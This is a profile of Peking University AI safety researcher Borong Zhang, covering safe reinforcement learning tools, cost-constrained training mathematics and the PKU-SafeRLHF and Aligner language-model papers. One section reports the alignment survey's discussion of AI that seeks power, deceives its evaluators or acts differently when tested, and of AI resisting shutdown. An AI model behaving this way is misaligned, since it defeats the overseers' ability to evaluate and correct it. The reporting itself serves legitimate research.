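# Borong Zhang: a researcher in Peking University's PKU-Alignment group

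## Who Borong Zhang is and what the public record shows

Borong Zhang is an AI safety researcher who publishes with a group at Peking University in Beijing. Most of Zhang's work is about training a system to do its task well while keeping the harm it causes under a fixed limit. Zhang worked on this problem with simulated robots in 2023, then with language models. In 2025 Zhang returned to robots, working on real-world models that steer a machine from camera images and written instructions. Zhang's best-known results are probably OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium, two pieces of shared research software. Zhang is also first author of two robot projects, SafeVLA and VLA-Arena.

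No homepage, interview or essay under Zhang's name alone has turned up, so the only sources on their career are author lists, footnotes and a couple of account pages.

### Papers and affiliations, 2023 to 2026

Zhang's name first appears in work on safe reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the safe variety also requires the agent to keep a separately measured harm below a limit. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library of such training methods and lists Jiaming Ji, Jiayi Zhou and Borong Zhang as its three core developers, with equal contributions. The paper came out in May, but its copyright line carries Zhang's name and the year 2022, so the programming probably began earlier. All ten authors give Peking University as their affiliation.

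Two months later, *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that plans ahead inside a learned model of its surroundings. The paper lists Zhang's affiliation as the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The institute appears again in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated test environments released in October. Ji, Zhang and Zhou share first authorship of that paper. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), released the same month, is a long survey of research on making AI systems follow human intentions. Its February 2024 version marks Zhang as one of four equal contributors.

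*Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of open language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and it lists Zhang as an author. The only institution it names under the author list is the company, Baichuan Inc., but Zhang was more likely an outside contributor than an employee, because the list also includes Yaodong Yang, the Peking University professor who leads Zhang's group, and several of the group's other members. The list is alphabetical by given name, and Zhang's contribution to the models is unknown.

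Both 2024 papers are about language models. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to correct a larger one's answers. *Aligner* lists a more specific affiliation than before, the Center for AI Safety and Governance within the Institute for AI. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) published a large dataset of model answers with safety labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* includes Zhang in a "core author list" of four and gives the affiliation only as "Peking University".

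*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies safe reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Borong Zhang shares first authorship with Yuhao Zhang and Ji. In the first version, from March, all seven authors have the same affiliation. The revised version also names a PKU-PsiBot Joint Lab, but it is unclear whether Borong Zhang belongs to it. The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference.

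*VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the same kind of model, followed on 27 December 2025. Its project page lists Zhang and colleagues at Peking University's Institute for AI, which is Zhang's latest affiliation on record. The latest dated record of any kind is the paper's poster at the ICML 2026 conference.

Zhang's affiliation is steady for about three years, but this doesn't establish that Zhang was enrolled or employed at the university, because the group's papers also list visitors under it. *Safety-Gymnasium* lists Jiayi Zhou under Peking University, with a footnote explaining that Zhou did the work on a visit. *SafeDreamer* has the same kind of note for its first author, Weidong Huang, who also gives Beihang University. Zhang has no such note on either paper, which is mild evidence against a short visit but leaves open whether they were a student, a research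 assistant or staff. Zhang's email address doesn't settle the question either, since Zhang and five other OmniSafe authors use private addresses, while two of the ten use student ones.

The only lead on Zhang's education is an aggregator that seems to draw on Google Scholar and lists "University of Macau" beside Zhang's name. None of the papers lists that affiliation, and no profile or group page confirms it. It could be a first degree, a later post or a mistake. Zhang's degree, its dates and how Zhang came to the Peking University group are unknown.

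### A namesake in Wisconsin

Automatic bibliographies merge two people named Borong Zhang. The *Borong Zhang* page on dblp, the main computer science bibliography, begins with a 2022 paper on inverse scattering, the problem of working out what an object is like from the waves it scatters. The next entries are the Peking University papers. The *Borong Zhang* page on csauthors, a similar site, has 17 entries. Twelve are preprints and published versions of eight Peking University works. The other five concern inverse scattering and ptychography, a way of rebuilding an image from overlapping diffraction patterns.

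*Solving the Wide-band Inverse Scattering Problem via Equivariant Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zepeda-Nunez and Li, 2022) is most likely by a different Borong Zhang. All three names are listed under the Department of Mathematics at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, including in a revised version dated 13 October 2023. Safety-Gymnasium and the alignment survey, which list a Borong Zhang at Peking University, came out that same month. Neither Leonardo Zepeda-Nunez nor Qin Li appears on any of the Peking University papers, and the subjects have nothing in common beyond neural networks. The ptychography papers are presumably by the Wisconsin mathematician too, since they belong to the same line of imaging mathematics.

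Researchers register an ORCID, a personal number, to prevent this confusion, but the csauthors page lists both Zhangs' papers under a single ORCID, which could belong to either of them. Co-authors are a safer way to tell whose papers are whose.

Two online accounts connect the software of 2023 to the robot work of 2025. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the account BorongZhang has the handle "muchvo" and a single public dataset, which contains the scenes for VLA-Arena and was last updated twelve days before the paper appeared. An account with the same handle on GitHub, where programmers share code, shows no real name, but its owner has pinned three projects to the top of the page: OmniSafe, Safety-Gymnasium and Safe Policy Optimization, the algorithm library that accompanies Safety-Gymnasium. The matching handle would be weak proof by itself, but together with the overlap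 in co-authors it leaves little doubt that the same person worked on both.

### Yaodong Yang's group and Zhang's co-authors

Yaodong Yang, who works on reinforcement learning, AI alignment and systems of interacting agents, leads the group behind these papers. According to SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a short biography from a Singapore conference on AI, Yang is an assistant professor at the Institute for AI and heads the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab. Yang previously earned a doctorate at University College London, lectured at King's College London and managed machine learning work at the insurer American International Group. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, a rather promotional project page, also lists Yang as executive director of the Center for AI Safety and Governance, the affiliation given on the Aligner paper. Neither page lists members.

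The group releases its code as PKU-Alignment, its name for a research team working on language model safety. But three of the four projects at the top of its GitHub page are safe reinforcement learning tools, which are also pinned on Zhang's account. The fourth and most popular, Safe RLHF, applies the same ideas to language models. Neither bibliography lists it among Zhang's work, so credit for that method should go to others in the group.

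Nine works make up Zhang's record with these colleagues. Yang is on all of them. The other main collaborators come and go with the subject:

| Work | First posted | Zhang's place | Jiaming Ji | Jiayi Zhou | Juntao Dai | Yuhao Zhang | Yuanpei Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OmniSafe* | May 2023 | 3rd of 10 | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| *SafeDreamer* | July 2023 | 4th of 5 | yes | – | – | – | – |
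| *Baichuan 2* | Sept 2023 | alphabetical | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| *Safety-Gymnasium* | Oct 2023 | 2nd of 10 | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| *AI Alignment* | Oct 2023 | 4th of 24 | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| *Aligner* | Feb 2024 | 5th of 9 | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| *PKU-SafeRLHF* | June 2024 | 3rd of 9 | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| *SafeVLA* | March 2025 | 1st of 7 | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
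| *VLA-Arena* | Dec 2025 | 1st of 9 | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |

Jiaming Ji is Zhang's constant co-author and is listed first on five of the nine papers, including those on both safe reinforcement learning tools and all the group's language-model papers among them. The order reverses only in 2025, when Zhang moves to the front and Ji towards the back. The group often shares first authorship, so author order is a poor guide to who did what, but the change is consistent with Zhang starting as one of several developers and later leading projects.

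Jiayi Zhou was the third collaborator on the early software and also worked on the survey. Yuhao Zhang and Yuanpei Chen first co-authored papers with Borong Zhang in the robotics work.

Juntao Dai needs a word of explanation, because Dai publishes under two given names. On arXiv, the preprint server, the fifth author of SafeVLA is "Josef Dai"; in the conference proceedings Zhang and colleagues print "Juntao Dai" in the same place, with the other six names unchanged. For Safety-Gymnasium dblp has the reverse, Juntao in the preprint and Josef at the conference. They are one person. (The VLA-Arena project page leaves Dai out altogether and prints Yishuai Cai's name twice, which looks like a slip.)

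### Reward, cost and a limit on harm

Designers of a delivery robot for busy pavements want it to deliver parcels quickly without hitting people. The obvious approach is a single score that adds a point for every parcel and subtracts points for every collision, but then someone has to choose how many points to subtract.

Suppose the robot earns one point per parcel. It can drive fast, delivering 20 parcels a day and hitting one person on average, or drive carefully, delivering 15 and hitting nobody. With a four-point penalty per collision, driving fast scores 16, so the robot learns to drive fast even though it hits people. With a six-point penalty, driving fast scores only 14, so it learns to drive carefully. But if a better motor lets it deliver 30 parcels a day by driving fast, it scores 24 even after losing six points, and the penalty no longer works. The designers have to find a new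 penalty each time the robot gets better at its job.

Safe reinforcement learning keeps two counts instead. The reward measures the task, here parcels. The cost measures unsafe events, here collisions, and the designers set a ceiling on it rather than a price. The mathematical form of this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. As Ji and colleagues set it out in *Safety-Gymnasium*, it consists of the situations the agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, the reward, one or more costs with a limit for each, the odds of starting in each situation, and a discount factor that makes later events count for less. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. With one cost, training looks for the policy that solves

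$$\max_{\pi}\; J^{R}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^{C}(\pi)\le d$$

where $J^{R}(\pi)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows π, $J^{C}(\pi)$ is the total cost it can expect, and $d$ is the limit. (The group's papers write $b$ for the limit.) Both totals are discounted sums: with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, whatever happens $t$ steps ahead counts γ to the power $t$ times its face value.

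If we ignore discounting and set the limit at 0.1 collisions a day, the robot can't drive fast every day, however many parcels that would deliver. A better motor doesn't raise the limit, and nobody has to decide how many parcels an injury is worth.

But the limit applies to an average. A robot that drives fast one day in ten and carefully on the other nine has an expected cost of exactly 0.1. With the original motor, it delivers 15.5 parcels a day, more than a robot that always drives carefully, so it counts as the better solution. Designers who want no collisions at all have to set the limit at zero, which makes training hard. Huang and colleagues point out in *SafeDreamer* that near zero, the usual methods tend to produce an agent that either breaks the limit or keeps it but cannot finish the task.

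## Safe reinforcement learning: test environments and algorithms

Researchers have to use simulations to find out whether an agent will stay within its cost limit and how much of the task it will give up to do so. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for this purpose. By 2023 it was out of date, and Zhang's first papers came out of an effort to replace it and to supply training algorithms for the replacement.

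### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym offered three robots and three tasks. It connected to the physics simulator MuJoCo through a package called mujoco-py, and it became hard to install because support for that package ended after 2021. Ji and colleagues also found design faults. One simulated distance sensor missed low objects. The cost at each step was either 0 or 1 by default, so nudging a vase counted the same as knocking it across the room, and hitting two things at once the same as hitting one.

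Safety-Gymnasium runs directly on MuJoCo. It has five robots for navigation tasks, from Point, which can only turn and drive forwards or backwards, to Ant, which has four legs and eight motors. The robots move to a series of goals, push a box, press the right buttons or follow a circle. They incur costs for entering hazard zones, moving fragile vases or touching pillars. Higher levels of a task have more obstacles.

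The velocity tasks use walking, hopping and swimming bodies. The faster the body moves, the more reward it gets, but every step above a speed limit adds a cost of 1. In the multi-agent versions, several controllers share one body, such as an ant with a separate controller for each leg. In other tasks, one robotic hand throws a ball to another. In one of these, a forefinger joint can swing 20 degrees either way but incurs a cost whenever it goes past 10.

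In Gymnasium, the standard interface for such simulations, a program sends an action and gets back five items: a new observation, the reward, two flags for whether the episode has ended, and extra information. The version that Ji and colleagues distribute returns the cost as a sixth item, so harm is included in the reward only if someone deliberately adds it.

Zhang's role is also clearer from the project's records than from the shared first authorship. An OmniSafe changelog, reproduced by the software security company Safety CLI, attaches Zhang's name to the GitHub account "muchvo", confirming the link suggested by the matching handles. That account made 38 of the first 65 commits (saved changes to the code) in the Safety-Gymnasium repository of Ji and colleagues. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* lists Ji's account as the publisher of the first five releases and Zhang's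 as the publisher of the next seven. Commits vary a lot in size, but Zhang was probably the main programmer of the environments.

### The Lagrangian method

The standard way to train an agent to keep a cost limit is the Lagrangian method. It puts a price on cost, much like the collision penalty for the delivery robot, but the designers don't choose the price. They choose the limit, and training looks for the price that enforces it. Huang and colleagues give the general form, here with $d$ for the limit:

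$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J^{R}(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J^{C}(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

The coefficient λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy's expected cost is above $d$, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ makes the whole expression arbitrarily low. A policy can therefore do well against the worst possible λ only if its expected cost is at most $d$.

Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to raise reward minus λ times cost. The second measures the cost and moves the multiplier, with a step size η:

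$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J^{C}(\pi)-d)\bigr)$$

So the multiplier rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has only two behaviours to choose from. Behaviour A earns a reward of 30 at a cost of 40, and behaviour B earns 22 at a cost of 20. With the multiplier at 0.3, A scores 30 − 0.3 × 40 = 18 and B scores 22 − 0.3 × 20 = 16, so the agent picks A. That puts it 15 over the limit. With a step size of 0.02, the multiplier goes up by 0.3 to 0.6, and now B wins by 10 to 6. But B is 5 under the limit, so the multiplier comes down by 0.1 a round:

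| Multiplier | Score of A | Score of B | Agent picks | Cost minus limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 | 16 | A | +15 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 10 | B | −5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12 | B | −5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 14 | B (tie) | −5 | 0.3 |

Below 0.4, A is again the better choice, and the cycle repeats. The cost averages exactly 25 over the four rounds, which meets the limit, but it isn't 25 in any single round. If the researchers stop training in the first round, their agent will exceed the limit by 60%.

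A real policy changes gradually, so it swings above and below the limit instead of jumping between two behaviours. Both happen because the multiplier is in effect a running total of past excesses, so it rises late and then stays high too long. Ji and colleagues found that a large step size makes the swings worse and a small one slows training. A high initial multiplier makes early exploration safer but can stop the agent from learning the task.

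One remedy is a PID controller, a method from engineering that also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. It can increase the multiplier while the cost is still rising towards the limit.

### What 16 algorithms did under the same limit

Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO), Safety-Gymnasium's companion library, has 16 algorithms, each in its own file so a reader can follow it from start to finish. Ji and colleagues ran them in 54 environments with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

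On the six single-agent velocity tasks, they compared PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores cost, with PPO-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO. PPO-Lag had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than PPO. Some of the lost reward was unavoidable because these tasks reward speed but also limit it.

PPO-Lag did less well on navigation, ending above the cost limit on six of the 20 first-level tasks. On some of the others, it stayed within the limit by hardly doing the task. When the Car robot had to press buttons, plain PPO earned a reward of 15.7 at a cost of 399. PPO-Lag reduced the cost to 12, but its reward was 0.1.

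At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) looks for the best small change to the policy that should still satisfy the limit, instead of relying on a slowly adjusted penalty. According to the SafePO documentation, CPO is steadier than PPO-Lag, which swings widely, but it breaks the limit more often and has a higher safety cost overall. The PID version is also steadier than PPO-Lag, and Ji and colleagues found that it earned similar rewards during training while spending less time far above the limit.

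Their summary that every safe algorithm stayed within the cost limit on the velocity tasks is true only of averages over the six tasks. TRPO-Lag, a close relative of PPO-Lag, had a cost of about 60 on the humanoid task, more than twice the limit, but low costs on other tasks kept its average within the limit.

### OmniSafe and the problem of comparing algorithms

That humanoid result also depends on which implementation of TRPO-Lag you run. Ji and colleagues tested three. Theirs earned 72% of plain PPO's reward at 2.4 times the cost limit. OpenAI's older code earned 5% of PPO's reward and incurred almost no cost. A third library earned 71% and stayed under the limit. A researcher could therefore make a new method look good or bad against TRPO-Lag by choosing which implementation to compare it with.

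OmniSafe is the group's attempt at a common framework. OpenAI's collection had only four algorithms, was not updated after its release and depended on a now-obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. The first version of OmniSafe, from May 2023, has 33 entries in its table of algorithms. Ji and colleagues include algorithms for agents that learn from their own fresh experience, reuse old experience, learn from a fixed dataset or plan with a learned model.

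OmniSafe mostly standardises the code around the algorithm. A part called the Adapter gives every algorithm the same way of interacting with an environment, and Wrappers handle tasks such as rescaling actions. Ji and colleagues explain in the 2024 journal version that a researcher can change the mathematical form of the safety problem by swapping the Adapter, with nearly everything else unchanged. OmniSafe's documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* provides default settings, scripts for repeating the benchmark, raw data and training logs.

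Different implementations of the same algorithm can still score differently. Ji and colleagues compared OmniSafe's version of plain PPO with those in two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On the ant task, OmniSafe scored 4,296, Tianshou 2,607 and Stable-Baselines3 1,781. On the half-cheetah task, OmniSafe scored 3,507, Tianshou 6,299 and Stable-Baselines3 5,075. Scores varied widely between runs in several of these cases, but comparing two algorithms is clearly more reliable when both run in the same framework.

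The changelog at Safety CLI shows some of Zhang's work as a core developer of OmniSafe. Zhang uploaded the tutorial, revised the settings for a class of algorithms, and fixed the tools for plotting results and running batches of experiments. Jiayi Zhou and Weidong Huang added several of the algorithms in the same release. Most of Zhang's entries concern making experiments repeatable, though one changelog is a small sample.

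### Why an average limit can hide a disaster

The delivery robot that drove fast one day in ten still kept within its limit on average. The main objection to all of this is that a limit on the average also allows rare, severe harm. Under a limit of 25, one episode in ten can have a cost of 250 if the others have none.

The average cost limits how often high-cost episodes can occur. Costs are never negative, so if the average is $d$, the share of episodes that cost $k$ or more is at most $d/k$ (Markov's inequality). With a limit of 25, up to one episode in ten could cost 250 or more, which is a weak guarantee. A limit near zero gives a much stronger one. If every unsafe event costs at least 1 and the average is 0.01, at most one episode in a hundred can contain an unsafe event. But this bounds only the frequency of harm. The constraint reflects severity only through the costs that the designers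 assign, so if a fatal crash and a scraped bumper both cost 1, it gives the agent no reason to prefer the scrape.

Some methods change the problem instead. Sauté (2022) gives the agent its remaining cost budget as an input and changes the reward so that the agent gains nothing by exceeding the budget. This is meant to keep the agent within the limit in almost every episode. Another method ends the episode as soon as the agent breaks the limit. Ji and colleagues included both in OmniSafe from the start. Huang and colleagues point out that methods like Sauté still don't reach zero violations in highly random environments, even with the limit set to zero.

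### SafeDreamer: planning under a limit near zero

Huang and colleagues designed *SafeDreamer* to keep cost close to zero while still completing the task. They built it on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model, which is a neural network that predicts what will happen next. SafeDreamer's world model compresses each camera image into a short code, then predicts the next code from the current one and the chosen action. It also predicts the reward and the cost, so the agent can try out actions inside the model, where a collision does no damage.

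One version plans afresh before every move:

1. It samples many short sequences of actions, some at random and some from a policy trained only for reward.
2. It plays each sequence through the world model and estimates the reward and cost. To check the limit, it scales the imagined cost up to the length of a whole episode.
3. If too few sequences come in under the limit, it keeps the ones with the lowest cost. If there are enough, it throws out the rest and keeps the safe ones with the highest reward.
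4. It samples new sequences close to the ones it kept and repeats the process. After a fixed number of rounds it carries out the first action only, and then plans again.

Planning with the world model is slow, so a second version uses the model only during training. This version uses it to generate sequences of 15 steps and trains a policy on them with the Lagrangian method. The policy then acts without planning.

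Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the agent sees only images. After two million training steps, the second version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method with a Lagrange multiplier, with 94.3% less cost. The reward matters because the robots start each episode in a safe place, so a robot that never moved would have no cost. On two of the tasks, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores cost.

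The version that planned before every move earned more reward when obstacles were moving, but the other version did better in the box-pushing task. The best strategy there was for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the box. The planning version had trouble finding this strategy, perhaps because it considered too few sequences of moves and looked only a short way ahead.

The method's weak point is its world model, because a plan that is safe in the model's predictions is safe in the simulator only if those predictions are right. Huang and colleagues found that changing the model's size and training had a large effect on cost, the measure of unsafe behavior. They also had to train a new model for each task.

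Zhang is not among this paper's three joint first authors, and the paper doesn't list each author's contributions. The experiments ran on Safety-Gymnasium and took several of the comparison algorithms from OmniSafe, so Zhang may have worked on that part, but this is a guess.

### Harms that nobody listed

Even a world model that predicts cost perfectly can predict only the costs that someone has defined. In Safety-Gymnasium, cost is calculated automatically from the objects a researcher places in the scene. Hitting a vase has a cost only because a programmer assigned one, and an agent can hit objects with no assigned cost without penalty. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are incomplete, especially for robots working alongside people, and that results may not carry over to complex real-world settings.

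The later *VLM-SAFE* (2025) partly addresses this. It applies a DreamerV3 world model to driving and learns from a fixed dataset. It also uses guidance from a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, and estimates the safety of the futures the world model predicts. The vision-language model could in principle detect a danger that no designer specified, but it could also miss some. *VLM-SAFE* still starts from a constrained Markov decision process, so the objection about averages presumably applies to it too.

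### Upkeep in 2025 and 2026

Development of these tools has mostly stopped, but people still use them. Ecosyste.ms' *Safe Policy Optimization* dates the last change to SafePO's code to March 2024. SafeDreamer's last update was in April 2024, according to *safe policy optimization*, a copy of a GitHub topic page. OpenTrain's *balance reward and safety optimization for safe reinforcement learning*, a page that tracks code for a 2024 paper, dates OmniSafe's last change to 17 March 2025. The page labels OmniSafe "stale" but also "best maintained" among the programs it lists for that paper.

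It is harder to tell whether Safety-Gymnasium is still maintained. Its latest packaged release, 1.2.1, is from August 2023, but Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO) was updated on 4 December 2025, though possibly only in a minor way. Safety-Gymnasium still attracts some interest. The package had 718 downloads in one month, apparently in 2025, and Ji and colleagues' repository received nine new questions and bug reports over a year. By mid-2026, PKU-Alignment had about 1,100 GitHub stars for OmniSafe, 571 for Safety-Gymnasium and 415 for SafePO, though starring a repository only bookmarks it.

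The software's aging dependencies may become a problem for new users. The repository record lists MuJoCo 2.3.0 as an exact requirement, and the installation notes rule out Python 3.11. Outdated dependencies were one of the group's main reasons for replacing Safety Gym.

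## Language models: the alignment survey, safety data and answer correction

By the autumn of 2023, Zhang was also working on language models, whose answers can help the person asking while harming someone else. People have to judge the harm in a written answer, because it can't be counted the way a simulator counts a robot's collisions.

Developers were already training chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its prediction becomes the chatbot's reward.

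The first language-model paper to list Zhang is *Baichuan 2*, from September 2023. Yang and colleagues trained its models on 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then turned the models into chatbots using example answers and RLHF. The evidence that this is the same Zhang is the author list and a first-page note, which lists Borong Zhang among seven authors affiliated with Peking University. The seven may have worked on the chatbots' safety, but this is a guess.

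### The alignment survey

*AI Alignment* came out a month later, with Zhang as fourth of 24 authors. Ji and colleagues seem to list Zhang among six contacts on the survey's GitHub page. The journal ACM Computing Surveys published the survey online in November 2025 under a new title, *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*, with Zhang as fifth author.

Ji and colleagues break alignment down into four objectives, which they abbreviate as RICE:

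- **Robustness:** the system behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request should still refuse when the user disguises it.
- **Interpretability:** people can understand the system's reasoning, and the system doesn't conceal it.
- **Controllability:** people can direct and correct the system, and it doesn't resist being shut down.
- **Ethicality:** the system respects society's norms and values.

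The survey divides alignment into two parts. Forward alignment is the training part, which covers learning from feedback such as human preferences and making sure that good behaviour continues when conditions change. During training, a system that follows people's real intentions may look just like one that seeks their approval by any means, and the difference may show only after release. Backward alignment covers testing systems, inspecting how they work and governing their use. It happens before, during and after training, and its findings change the requirements for the next round of training.

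Researchers disagree about how much alignment should include. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by other researchers, contrasts the four objectives with a 2022 scheme that treats robustness and monitoring as safety problems separate from alignment with human values. There is a case for that separation, because a self-driving car that crashes in fog may have faulty perception rather than the wrong objective. But Ji and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a system keeps the right objective under new conditions, so the two views differ less than the contrast suggests.

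Ethicality is harder to defend. The survey defines it partly as following global moral standards, but also cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that modern society has no unified standard. Ji and colleagues answer that some values recur across cultures, citing a study of 20 countries that identified ten of them. Such broad agreement doesn't determine how a chatbot should handle a disputed political question. The four objectives can also conflict, for instance when the person in control orders something unethical, and the definitions don't establish which takes priority.

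### Risk, and how much of the view is Zhang's

Ji and colleagues take seriously the possibility of losing control of AI. They discuss systems that seek power because power helps with almost any goal, systems that deceive the people evaluating them, and systems that are harmless alone but harmful together. In one example, from simulated evolution, agents learned to recognise when researchers were testing them and reproduced more slowly during the tests. They also cite an earlier study which found that language models tended to suggest power-seeking actions and that RLHF, one of the group's own tools, made the tendency stronger.

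The survey also describes features that make AI both more useful and more dangerous, such as awareness of its own situation, long-term goals and internet access. Ji and colleagues concede that some of these are speculative, but want to discuss them early because they think uncontrolled advanced AI "may be just one step away". They say the possible outcomes include threats to humanity's existence.

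An abstract on a co-author's page, apparently from the first version of Ji and colleagues' survey, quotes a public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The second version's abstract omits the quotation, and by February 2024 the abstract says only that risks from misalignment grow as AI becomes more capable. The authors probably hadn't changed their minds. *对齐的理论、技术与评估(Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)*, a Chinese-language overview by Ji, Qiu and colleagues from July 2024, includes the same statement in its abstract. Zhang isn't one of the overview's four authors.

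The survey is the closest Zhang has come to a public position on AI risk, but it gives the joint views of more than twenty people, and outsiders cannot tell who wrote the passages on risk. As one of four equal contributors, Zhang presumably accepts its general argument. Zhang's views on how likely a catastrophe is, and how soon it might happen, are unknown. PKU-SafeRLHF, which has fewer authors, cites the same extinction statement, but only to support the milder claim that unchecked language models could seriously harm society.

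### PKU-SafeRLHF: separate labels for help and harm

*PKU-SafeRLHF* applies the separation of reward and cost to text. Zhang is third author of both the nine-author 2024 preprint and the 13-author paper that Ji and colleagues published at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. The dataset contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 preference comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Language models instructed to ask for something harmful wrote 78% of the prompts, and small models based on Meta's Llama family wrote the answers.

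For each pair of answers, annotators decided which was more helpful and, separately, which was safer. Helpfulness meant accuracy, relevant detail and following instructions. An answer could count as safe even if the question was dangerous.

In one pair of answers that Ji and colleagues print, the user asks how to break into a government database. Both answers offer advice, and both are labelled "unsafe" and "severe harm". The annotators found the first answer more helpful and the second safer. If they had recorded only one overall preference, the data wouldn't show that the more helpful answer was also the less safe one. Sometimes the two judgements agree. When a user asked how to bribe an official, the annotators found the reply that warned against it and suggested a lawyer both more helpful and safer.

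The safety labels cover 19 categories of harm, including insults, privacy violations, cybercrime and human trafficking, at three levels of severity:

| Level | Effect | Response needed | Share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, within the law | Simple personal measures | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Serious damage to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help | 72.5% |
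| Severe | Large-scale harm to groups | National or international resources | 14% |

Some definitions are political. The examples of moderate harm include an unauthorised medium-sized protest and undermining the government's credibility. A chatbot trained on such labels could learn to treat advice on a peaceful protest as harmful, and a limit on harmful answers would then discourage that advice just as it discourages bomb recipes. In the 2025 version, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that regions differ in what they consider harmful, that the data focuses on English and that biases may remain.

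The labels are also noisy. The 28 annotators worked with suggestions from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time. GPT-4's own labels matched the researchers' slightly more often, at 86.2%.

### Training a chatbot on two scores

Ji and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model and a cost model. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a helpfulness score $R$. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

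$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\bigl(R(A,x)-R(B,x)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

The cost model gives each answer a score $C$, which should be positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is harmless. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures the model's errors. The formula in the paper is

$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma(s_w\,C(y_w,x))+\log\sigma(s_l\,C(y_l,x))\bigr]$$

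where $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and each $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The loss is low when the scores have the right signs.

In both versions of the paper, this formula seems to be missing a comparison between the two answers, which the surrounding text says these terms are added to. Without that comparison, training would not distinguish a minor harm from a severe one. The omission is probably a printing error, because the finished model's scores did follow people's safety grades, with zero close to the boundary they set between safe and unsafe.

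Ji and colleagues then used both models to train chatbots with Safe RLHF, the group's version of the Lagrangian method for language models. Zhang did not co-write the Safe RLHF paper or the paper on BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the group.

A limit on average cost is weaker for language models than for simulated robots. Harmless answers have negative costs, so very safe answers can offset a harmful one, whereas a robot's cost is never negative. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero.

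For comparison, Ji and colleagues also trained chatbots with ordinary RLHF on a single overall preference. They tested three models, each a version of Alpaca, which is Llama with extra training in following instructions. The table shows how often the trained model beat its original:

| Model | Helpfulness, single preference | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, single preference | Harmlessness, separate labels |
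|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better every time, though the improvement in Alpaca1's harmlessness was tiny. But the experiment changed the training method along with the labels, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each. In direct comparisons, models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF beat models trained on BeaverTails more than 80% of the time on both measures.

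The severity labels were also used in a filter for harmful conversations. The filter distinguished safe conversations from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy, compared with 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2. It was worse at judging severity, and recognised only 64% of severe cases as severe.

*PoEM*, a September 2026 paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, cites the dataset.

### Aligner: correcting the answer instead of the model

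Retraining a large chatbot is expensive, and outsiders can't do it if the company keeps the model's parameters private. *Aligner* leaves the chatbot unchanged and uses a smaller model to rewrite its answers. Zhang is the fifth of eight authors in the earlier version and the fifth of nine in the later one. The paper was an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2024.

Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, a large Llama 2 model and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving good ones unchanged. The result was a training set of 50,000 examples. Given a question $x$ and an original answer $y_o$, the correcting model $\mu_\phi$ learns to produce the corrected answer $y_c$ by minimising

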